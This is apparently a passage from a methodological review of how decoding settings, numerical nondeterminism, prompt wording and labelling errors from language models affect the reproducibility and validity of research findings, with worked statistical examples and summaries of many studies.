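| Tree search | 16 | 0.077 | 0.1% |

At the same temperature setting, two methods were therefore almost perfectly repeatable, while tree search was hardly repeatable at all. Flandre and colleagues suggest that small deviations early in the tree grow with each step. In tree search, the model is also asked for loosely related ideas, and many possible answers are about equally good.

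With tree search, the prompt could not explain 54 to 96 percent of the variance in recall, the share of true connections that the method found. But in 235 of the 288 combinations of model, prompt and map pair, recall was the same in all five runs, even though the links were almost entirely different. Average recall was only about 4 percent, so in many cases the runs probably agreed because none of them found any true connections.

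The second experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, which researchers can run themselves, and compared five decoding settings. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at each step, here two or six. Contrastive decoding penalises tokens that are too similar to the text so far. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Decoding | Qwen, direct linking | Ministral, direct linking | Qwen, concept expansion | Ministral, concept expansion |
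|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.7 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 88.5 | 91.7 | 62.3 | 79.1 |
| Beam search, 6 candidates | 81.7 | 91.1 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Contrastive, weak penalty | 84.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Contrastive, strong penalty | 20.2 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Even excluding the strong penalty, which ruined the output, the choice of decoding method changed accuracy by 4 to 17 points, and no method was best in every case. But accuracy is a weak measure of the quality of the maps. In the first experiment, the same number of randomly chosen links scored 100 percent, while the best model scored 92 percent.

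Chance matters less than Flandre and colleagues conclude. They call it central even when researchers control the decoding, because up to 62 percent of the variance in these two methods remained unexplained. But by their own estimate, only 65 of 12,000 combinations of condition and measure needed more than five runs for a reasonably precise average, so repeated runs hardly differed. Much of the unexplained variance probably comes from interactions between three or more factors, which their analysis left out.

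### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Greedy decoding has no random draw, but the scores it compares can change slightly between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because each result is rounded back down.

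A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor splits into parts. The split can depend on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this dependence is the main reason online models give varying answers at temperature zero. Willison (2025) reports that the company rejected the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The processor does the same thing each time it gets the same batch, but the batch changes with the number of other users.

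Thinking Machines Lab also released replacement routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built on these routines in SGLang, a program for running language models. Hardware and software can cause further differences. Flandre and colleagues note that a service such as OpenRouter may send requests for the same model to several providers, which can run it at different precisions.

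The rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. They also compared number formats on another processor, where 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and none in FP32.

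Even rare token changes can affect many texts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a version of the model on school mathematics problems, then had it answer 256 questions with greedy decoding. At least one token differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 in 53.8 percent of the answers. The token changed at 197 of about 30,000 positions, or 0.65 percent. If each token in an answer of average length (119 tokens) had that chance of changing independently, 54 percent of answers would differ, almost exactly the observed figure.

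Batch size can distort comparisons between models trained on different data subsets. If one model answers its prompts one at a time and the other in batches of 32, more than half of their greedy answers might differ even if the models are identical. Researchers should use the same hardware and batch size for both models, and run one of them at two batch sizes to measure how much its answers change.

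A single test can miss the effect of batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half the positions. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 guide to running such models, one Qwen3-8B prompt produced the same text when run alone, in a mixed batch, and in two of three batches of identical prompts. In the other batch of identical prompts, which had eight, the text diverged at token 58.

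When a model reasons at length, its output has more chances to diverge between set-ups. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, the answers to more than 90 percent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 differed at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Accuracy on MATH500 was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point across the set-ups in BF16. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 percentage points, or nearly three problems.

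Rounding also affected accuracy when the models sampled their answers. With 16 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, the same model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mostly to numerical precision. But for a model that is right half the time, random sampling alone would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/480}$, or 2.3 points, over 480 independent attempts. The rounding errors may therefore change accuracy no more than a new random seed would, and averaging over more attempts reduces their effect.

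FP32 makes greedy decoding much more repeatable, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues instead stored the weights in 16 bits and calculated in 32, which used 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent. Fine-tuning can also help a little. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that ordinary training on relevant text reduced the number of changed tokens by 22 percent, probably because it made the model more confident. Adding a penalty for near-ties lowered the share of differing answers from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 percent.

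### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures two kinds of stability, because repeating a prompt shows only how a model responds to that prompt. Sampling stability is how little the result varies when the same prompt is run again, and perturbation stability is how little it varies when irrelevant details of the prompt change. The paper compares these to test-retest and parallel-forms reliability in psychology.

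Their models chose between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced each amount 50 times. These choices give the model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment at which it picks the two options equally often. A model that chose only by average payoff would switch from the gamble to the sure payment at about 10 tokens.

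They then changed the prompt in ways that should not matter. They reworded it, added irrelevant sentences, swapped the order of the options, or presented all 11 amounts together instead of separately. Some of the results, in game tokens, were:

| Model | Repeated runs (standard deviation) | Rewording (range, 80% of versions) | Order of options (range) | Amounts together or separate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
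| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

These figures measure spread, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable model, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as "substantially more stable" than the others. The columns are also not directly comparable, because a range over many versions is larger than a standard deviation even if all the variation is due to chance. The middle 80 percent of a normal distribution spans about 2.6 standard deviations, which is 0.80 for Claude Opus 5. If each version's result was as noisy as the repeated runs, noise could explain most of the 0.860 for rewording. Noise is less likely to explain the 1.459, which is the difference between only two conditions.

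The other three models were stable in both senses, probably because they calculated the average payoff and chose the larger number. That stability did not extend to other gambles. When the payoffs were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was indifferent to risk at an average payoff of $10, but at $10 million it accepted a sure payment about 8 percent below the average. A researcher who tested it only with small sums could repeat and reword the question many times and still wrongly conclude that it is always indifferent to risk.

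The causal maps show the same problem with a much smaller change. Direct linking gave nearly identical links on every run, but two choices about how the prompt encoded the same maps significantly changed the scores in 29 and 35 of 54 comparisons, respectively. The average effect on precision, the share of proposed connections that were correct, was about two percentage points. Flandre and colleagues counted five nearly identical runs as separate observations, so the effects are less certain than their tests imply. Still, repeating one version of the prompt would not have revealed them, because a model can answer consistently under one reasonable setting and give a different, equally consistent answer under another.

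## What happens to findings when model outputs become data?

Researchers usually count a model's labels, average the values it extracts or put them into a regression, and publish the result rather than the individual outputs. Errors in single outputs may cancel out, but they can also add up to a false finding. Even two equally accurate models can lead to opposite conclusions.

### A false gap between two groups

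Imagine that 30 percent of abstracts in both economics and environmental science use machine learning. A fine-tuned model finds 90 percent of the true cases in each field. It also wrongly answers "yes" for 10 percent of the other economics abstracts and 20 percent of the other environmental science abstracts. If $\pi$ is the true share, $s$ the share of true cases the model finds and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share it labels "yes" is

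$$q=s\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

This gives 0.27 + 0.07 = 34 percent for economics and 0.27 + 0.14 = 41 percent for environmental science. With 2,000 abstracts per field, the gap of 7 points has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the model's labels were equally common in both fields, a gap that large would arise by chance about five times in a million. The researcher would therefore report a highly significant difference, even though the true difference is zero.

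A second model, trained on another subset, could have the two false-positive rates swapped. It would then label 41 percent of the economics abstracts "yes" and 34 percent of the others, reversing the finding with the same statistical significance. On a test set with equal numbers from both fields, both models would have an accuracy of 86.5 percent and an F1 score of 0.80, so the researcher could not use these scores to choose between the models or to detect that the gap is false.

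Labelling more abstracts with the first model makes matters worse:

| Abstracts per field | Reported gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 points | 4.8 | −2.5 to 16.5 |
| 2,000 | 7 points | 1.5 | 4.0 to 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 7 points | 0.5 | 6.1 to 7.9 |
| 200,000 | 7 points | 0.2 | 6.7 to 7.3 |

A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the 7-point gap this model would produce across all the abstracts. With 200 abstracts per field, the interval is at least wide enough to include the true value.

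Errors do less harm when the error rates are the same in both groups. The reported gap is then $(s-f)$ times the true gap, so a model with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ turns a true gap of 10 points into 8. Such errors can shrink a gap but cannot create one, and they cannot reverse it as long as $s$ is larger than $f$.

*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using such labels, gives a more general rule. If $\beta^*$ is the slope from a regression of the true label on some variable, the model's labels give

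$$\beta=\beta^*+\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing the model's *error* (its label minus the true one) on the same variable. In the example, the average error is 4 points in economics and 11 in environmental science, so $\lambda$ is 7 points. Overall accuracy says little about $\lambda$, which depends on where the errors fall.

The error rates in the example are invented, and random subsets of one pool may rarely produce such large differences. Laurer and colleagues found only small average effects on validity even when the training data came from a single group. But a difference of one or two percentage points in the error rates is enough to mislead a study with a very large sample.

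### A pay gap that more data could not correct

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a real case in which a language model with 7 billion parameters labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and a regression then compared pay. Remote jobs paid an estimated 9 percent more (0.086 log points) with the model's labels, and about 15 percent more (0.14 log points) after a correction based on reading a sample of the postings.

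The model was almost always right when it labelled a job as remote, but it missed 55 percent of the remote jobs. It caught postings that mentioned remote work at the top of a short text, but missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8 percent more than comparable ones it caught. Counting them as "not remote" lowered the average pay of the remote group and raised that of the non-remote group.

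Farahat estimates that about two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. Researchers often check a classifier by reading a sample of the texts it flagged, but here that check would have found almost no errors. In all 200 datasets that Farahat resampled at the original size, the ordinary 95 percent interval did not contain the true pay gap.

When errors are random and the category is rare, false positives do more damage than misses. Suppose 1 percent of texts belong to a category, and a model finds all of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. Its error rate is just under 1 percent, yet the estimated share is about twice the true share, and about half the texts it flags are wrong. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) likewise warns that classifiers with error rates below 1 percent can substantially bias a regression.

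Measurement error can also make a true effect look too small. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) revisits a study that used a topic model, an older method, to measure how typical a passage was of women's speech. Correcting for measurement error made most of the estimated effects 50 to 100 percent larger.

### Wrong groups and missing answers

Errors have a similar effect when researchers use a model's labels to sort people into groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tests tools that predict voters' race from their names. One tool, WRU, labelled 82 percent of Black voters as White when given only surnames. In the sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. If there were equal numbers of both, and the tool labelled every White voter correctly but mislabelled 82 percent of Black voters at random, the people it labelled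 White would be 44 percent Democrats and the gap would shrink to 29 points. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) finds the same kind of shrinkage with BISG, a widely used method that combines surnames with addresses.

A model may also give no answer. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Haiku, a small Claude model, left 75 percent of Black voters and 67.5 percent of White voters without a label, compared with 18.2 percent of Hispanic and 29.4 percent of Asian voters. If the four groups were the same size and all of Haiku's labels were correct, a researcher who dropped the unlabelled voters would estimate the Black share at 12 percent instead of the true 25 percent.

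### How often do wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. Its title is a play on p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The study covers 37 labelling tasks, such as classifying the ideology of party manifestos or the stance of tweets, drawn from 21 social science datasets. The researchers gave these tasks to 18 models, from Llama models with a billion parameters to GPT-4o. They used five to seven prompts per task, set the temperature to zero, and collected 13 million labels.

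They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compared how common a label was in two groups of texts. About half used information that came with the data, such as the author's gender, and the rest split the texts by keyword. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels. They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion, taking the human labels as correct:

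- a false positive, where only the model's labels gave a significant difference
- a missed effect, where only the human labels did
- a wrong sign, where both did, but in opposite directions

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. It is the sum of the three rates divided by two:

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positive | Missed effect | Wrong sign |
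|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 31.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

Larger models missed fewer effects and got the direction wrong less often, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest model. Even when a model's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41 to 77 percent on average, depending on the model. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

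Wrong conclusions were most common near the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When the human labels gave a p-value just above it, the risk of a false positive was close to 70 percent. Some of this risk is unavoidable, since changing a few labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04, and a second team of human coders would also change some conclusions. The risk also stayed high far from the threshold, which is more worrying.

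Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a conclusion would be correct. In one task with 489 essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues tried to use the task, the model, its F1 score, the style of prompt and the p-value to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Together these explained only 15 percent of the variation, so researchers could not rely on them to tell whether a particular finding is correct.

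The rates also depend on how the study defines an error. A difference that is not significant in the human labels may still be real but too small to detect, so some "false positives" may be correct. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which made the human labels more trustworthy but probably made the tasks easier than those researchers face in practice.

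### Accidental and deliberate error

The 31 to 50 percent in the table is the risk of a wrong conclusion for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt without knowing which will give the right answer. If $\Phi$ is the set of reasonable combinations and $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$ is 1 when combination $\phi$ leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 otherwise, this risk is the average of $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$ over $\Phi$. A dishonest researcher can try many combinations and report whichever one gives the desired result. If 2 of 100 combinations produce a false positive, the honest researcher has a 2 percent risk of reporting one, but a dishonest researcher can always find one by trying all 100.

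For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses without a significant difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination that produced a false positive. They could also hide 98.1 percent of the significant differences and reverse 68.3 percent. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false positive in 69.7 percent of cases and hide a difference in 68.1 percent.

Such high figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5 percent false-positive rate would give at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because combinations that label the same texts are not independent. Still, the 94.4 percent figure shows that a single significant result means little if researchers do not report how many combinations they tried.

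### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Baumann and colleagues varied the model and the prompt but did not fine-tune anything, so their figures do not measure what happens when the training subset changes. Changing the subset could still change a study's conclusion, because that can happen whenever error rates shift by different amounts in different groups, whatever the cause. The risk may be smaller, though, because two models fine-tuned from the same base model on subsets of one pool probably make more similar errors than a Llama model and GPT-4o do.

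Researchers can deliberately produce wrong results with fine-tuned models too. Someone who has labelled 5,000 abstracts could train a hundred LoRA models on different subsets and publish the most convenient result, although Baumann and colleagues argue that trained classifiers leave a researcher fewer choices than prompts do.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) compares the labels that generative models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave to three political datasets. Switching from one model's labels to another's could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Six models labelled about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil, and 46 percent of the tweets were mislabelled by at least one model. The five generative models were all wrong on 298 of the tweets,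 but RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly.

For each pair of models, they also calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of mislabelled texts. It averaged 0.52 between two generative models and 0.24 between a generative model and RoBERTa, compared with about 0.13 if the errors were independent. Agreement among several generative models is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct. They did not report the overlap between RoBERTa models trained on different subsets, which would show how much the errors depend on the training examples.

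They do warn against relying on one split of the data. When they divided a dataset into ten parts and trained RoBERTa on nine at a time, it could score 0.81 on one held-out part and 0.90 on another. Little of this difference has to come from the training examples, because any two training sets share eight ninths of their texts. With about 290 test texts in each part and an accuracy of 85 percent, chance differences between the test texts alone would put six or seven percentage points between the highest and lowest of ten scores.

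Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, come closer to varying the training data. They repeated a published study that found that politicians from left-leaning German parties more often present themselves as warm and caring. They ran 960 versions of the analysis, 288 of them with fine-tuned models. These models' training examples either included or left out subtle cases, and either had equal numbers in each category or kept the natural proportions.

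Most versions agreed with the direction of the original finding, although many intervals included zero, especially when the researchers analysed only 300 sentences per party. The choice of algorithm changed the estimates more than the makeup of the training data. This is evidence that a finding can hold across quite different training sets, but it concerns only one finding, and the researchers did not draw repeated random subsets. Models also failed to classify some sentences, a problem that published papers seldom mention. One fine-tuned model failed completely in 36 versions, and the sentences that models left unclassified were unevenly spread across the parties.

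Some measures depend more than others on which model produces them. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The models ranked the calls similarly on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85. The relation between sentiment and stock returns had the same sign and significance with every model, though its size varied. For some other measures, the sign depended on the model. Agreement was lowest, at 0.23, when the prompt defined the measure as a count of specific terms divided by the length of the text, so a precise definition does not guarantee consistent measurement.

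### When the output is a fact from a paper

In text mining, the effect of an error depends on what the researcher does with the extracted values. If a model changes 450 °C to 540 °C in one of 10,000 rows, the average temperature rises by only 0.009 °C. But if no other paper reports a temperature above 500 °C, a researcher looking for the highest temperature anyone has tried will wrongly conclude that it is 540 °C.

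Some conclusions depend on a single extracted number. In *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) tested language models, mainly ChatGPT, on setting a safe daily dose for a chemical. Toxicologists usually calculate this limit by dividing a dose from an animal study by several safety factors, so if a model extracts a dose ten times too high, the limit will also be ten times too high. Bassan and colleagues recommend keeping search, extraction and summary as separate steps, with experts in charge of the interpretation.

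A correct number can also end up in the wrong row. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026), seven recent models extracted measurements from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. The models usually found the binding strength, but they correctly identified the protein preparation it belonged to only 80.7 percent of the time. A researcher who used these data to compare preparations would have some measurements in the wrong group, even if every number was right.

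Romanov and colleagues ran each extraction five times. The models got 76.4 percent of the items right every time and 4.4 percent wrong every time, and the other 19.2 percent varied between runs. One model, Kimi K2.6, scored 95.2 percent in one run and 78 to 80 percent in the other four. Taking the majority answer can correct many of the items that vary, but not those that are always wrong. Nearly all the models' answers also differed from the original human-made dataset in the same places, which exposed several mistakes in it.

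Physicists used an agent based on Claude Fable 5 to automate a collection of published limits on dark matter. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) reports that the agent processed 100 papers twice, with usable results from both runs for 92. The error changed by about 0.5 percent between runs for a typical paper, and by at least 26 percent for seven papers. Those seven would hardly affect a median, but they could matter in a chart that shows the strongest limit anyone has found.

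### Extraction studies that repeat the fine-tuning

These three projects used general models without fine-tuning. The most extensive experiment on training subsets for extraction is older than they are. In *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, Majdik, Graham and colleagues (2024) used conflict-of-interest statements in published papers to find out which medical researchers had received money from which companies. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa labelled the author "Sunakawa Y" as an organisation, so a dataset built from its output would have listed the payments without the person who received them.

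Majdik and colleagues drew 2,500 random subsets of different sizes from 490 hand-labelled statements and used them to fine-tune four models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2. The top F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 across the models, and the gains from more data levelled off at about 440 to 530 sentences. The number of sentences and the number of names per sentence together explained 61 to 79 percent of the variation in F1. The remaining 21 to 39 percent includes the effects of which statements were in the subset, chance in training, and any nonlinear relationship that a linear model misses. They did not report how the number of payments found would change from one subset to another, which researchers studying industry funding need to know.

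*Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) used a filter to select half of the examples that contained names of genes, chemicals and the like, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on that half. This model beat one trained on the full data on three of four datasets, which suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. Because the half was not chosen at random, the result does not show how much models trained on two random halves would differ.

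*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) randomly split 3,748 images of bank cheques into training and test sets in three different ways and fine-tuned five models on each training set. Scores varied noticeably more between splits for models with fewer than a billion parameters than for larger ones. Two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, differed by 0.002 in F1, which was less than the variation between splits, so a study with one split could have ranked either first. The test images changed along with the training images, so the variation can't be attributed to the training data alone.

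### Does fine-tuning on science make a model more factual?

Some researchers ask a model for facts without giving it a paper to read. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* and found that those fine-tuned on scientific texts were less factual overall than the general models they came from. They asked each model to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then to supply references. Automated tools checked whether a survey paper or web search results supported the claims, and whether the references existed.

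The fine-tuned models did worse on all of these checks when the researchers pooled the results. They also assigned lower probabilities to their own words while using more confident language. But the size of the effect differed a great deal between measures:

| General model and scientific version | Claims supported by survey paper | Claims supported by web search | Valid references |
|---|---|---|---|
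| Tulu-2-7B and SciTulu-7B | 0.627 and 0.632 | not measured | 0.059 and 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B and SciTulu-70B | 0.656 and 0.655 | 0.662 and 0.653 | 0.300 and 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 and 0.628 | 0.604 and 0.629 | – |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and also penalise answers with too few claims or references. For the two Tulu pairs, support for claims hardly changed, while the score for valid references fell sharply. OpenScholar did worse than its base model on one test of claims and better on the other. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are less reliable for every type of error, which is true of the pooled results but not of every pair. The automated checks agreed only modestly with human experts, so small differences in the claim scores may mean little.

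The comparison does not show that scientific texts by themselves make a model less factual. The models in each pair differ in their whole fine-tuning procedure as well as their data, and another selection of papers might have given a different result. The comparison also tests what a model recalls from training, and a model with the paper in its prompt may behave differently.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) also found that fine-tuning gave little advantage over a general model. They compiled more than 28,000 questions and answers about software for estimating genetic risk and fine-tuned a model on them. Human evaluators judged 61.9 percent of its answers correct in a comparison of the tools, against 61.4 percent for Google's Gemini, which had written the training answers. At that accuracy, more than a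 third of the entries in a table compiled from the model's answers would be wrong.

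## Can a model trained on a group's texts stand in for the group?

To study how a group of people sees the world, a researcher can fine-tune a model on what the group writes or reads, ask it questions, and treat its answers as evidence about the group. This only works if the training data changes the answers. If a model fine-tuned on Republican tweets gave the same answers as one fine-tuned on Democratic tweets, those answers would not be evidence about either party. But a different sample of Republican tweets would also change the answers somewhat, so the researcher has to distinguish differences between the parties from differences between samples.

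### Partisan tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) counted US Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They collected about 4.8 million tweets from each group and fine-tuned a separate copy of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on each set.

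A national survey in April 2020, just after the last of these tweets, asked people to rate 30 public figures and groups. For each one, both models completed a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier scored the completions, and Jiang and colleagues used the average score as the party's attitude. They then checked whether the party with the warmer attitude by this measure had also given the higher rating in the survey.

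| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the name | 93.3% |
| GPT-3 told to answer as a Democrat or Republican, best prompt | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 trained on the tweets from scratch, "X is the" | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X" | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is a" | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is" | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is the" | 97.3% |

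The best of four prompts got about 29 of the 30 items right, while averaging the sentiment of real tweets got 28. The language model's advantage of about one item may be smaller on new items, since the best prompt was identified using these same 30. With this prompt, 65 percent of the Republican model's completions and 70 percent of the Democratic model's appeared in the training tweets.

### News diets

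Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, used what people read instead of what they write. They fine-tuned BERT on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR, then turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Requiring most businesses to close is ___". The score for an answer $w$, such as "necessary", is

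$$s(w)=\frac{\sum_{w'}P_{\text{outlet}}(w')}{P_{\text{BERT}}(w)}$$

where the sum runs over the answer and its synonyms. Dividing by the original BERT's probability is a way to allow for what the base model had already learned.

These scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience that chose the answer, accounting for about a fifth of the variance. BERT that had not been fine-tuned on news reached 0.274. Leaving out the synonyms cut the fine-tuned models' correlation to 0.190, so the scoring method mattered at least as much as the fine-tuning.

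Part of the correlation may not come from differences between audiences. Some answers were popular with everyone in spring 2020, and training on a week of news from any outlet could have made them more probable. A stricter test would be to swap the models and check whether the Fox News model predicts CNN's audience less well than the CNN model does.

The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with a correlation of 0.104 across all questions. The correlation was 0.376 for questions about how the national economy had developed, but negative for questions about people's own past finances. News coverage contains little information about whether a particular household can afford to retire. Chu and colleagues do not claim that their models can replace surveys.

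### Restaurant reviews

In *Polling Latent Opinions*, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on Yelp reviews, where star ratings show what the writers thought. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 reviews of American restaurants and had it write 10,000 more. The distribution of star ratings in the generated reviews closely matched the real one, with a correlation of 0.996.

The model did poorly on a more specific question. Real reviews containing "no vegetarian options" are mostly negative, but when prompted with this phrase, the model wrote mostly positive ones. Balancing the star ratings in the training data did not solve the problem, which Feldman and colleagues suspect came from a positive bias in the original GPT-2. They got realistic results only after training five separate models, one for each star rating.

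The researchers then removed every review containing "vegetarian options" from the training data and asked the model about vegetarian options. Among 97 real three-star reviews with such phrases, about 40 percent were positive. The model trained without the phrase wrote positive reviews 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 40.7 percent for the model trained with it. The first model's result may not show that it extrapolated, because a model trained only on three-star reviews will probably write mixed reviews about almost anything. The figure for the real reviews also has a standard error of five percentage points, which is too large to show which model was closer to the truth.

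### Comparing the gap between groups with the gaps within them

The main results of these studies come from one set of texts per group. To find out how much of a gap between two groups is noise, a researcher can train several models on separate parts of each group's texts:

1. Divide each group's texts into five parts of equal size, keeping all of an author's texts in the same part.
2. Fine-tune ten models, one per part, from the same base model and with the same settings but different random seeds.
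3. Ask every model the same question equally often and record the share of favourable answers.
4. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

Suppose the results, in percent, are:

| Group | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 58 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 51 | 54 | 47 | 57 | 51 | 52 |

The gap is 8 points. If the groups' texts did not differ, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and any five of the ten models could equally well have been group A. There are

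$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

ways to choose them. Only two of these put A ahead by 8 points or more, and another two put B ahead by as much, so the p-value is 4/252, or 0.016. If every model in one group had scored above every model in the other, it would have been 2/252, or about 0.008, the smallest two-sided value this design can give.

A study that used one of these models per group could have found anything from an 18-point lead for A to a 2-point lead for B. If each model gave 1,000 answers, the usual standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, so the 18-point lead would seem beyond doubt.

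The number of parts limits how many questions the researcher can test. To test 30 items separately with a standard (Bonferroni) correction, each needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or 0.0017:

| Parts per group | Ways to relabel | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

Five parts per group are therefore too few for 30 separate tests, but enough for a single test of the average gap over all items. Seven parts are enough for both. Fine-tuning a small model on each part need not take long. Feldman and colleagues fine-tuned each of theirs in two to three hours on one graphics card. Jiang and colleagues had enough tweets to divide each party's into five parts of about 950,000 each.

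Each model learns from only a fifth of the texts, so it will usually be noisier than a model trained on all of them, but averaging the five makes up for much of this. The parts must not overlap, because shared texts would make models from the same group artificially alike, and the gap between groups would then be too easy to detect.

A small p-value shows that the two sets of texts differ in a way that affects the answers. The cause could be opinion or something like the length of the tweets, since datasets leave recognisable traces of their formatting in what a model writes.

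### Who writes the texts?

Splitting a corpus cannot show whether its writers resemble the group, because all five parts come from the same writers. In *CommunityLM*, both models rated the politician Andrew Yang highly, probably because of who uses Twitter. Averaging real tweets gave the same result, so a better language model would not have helped.

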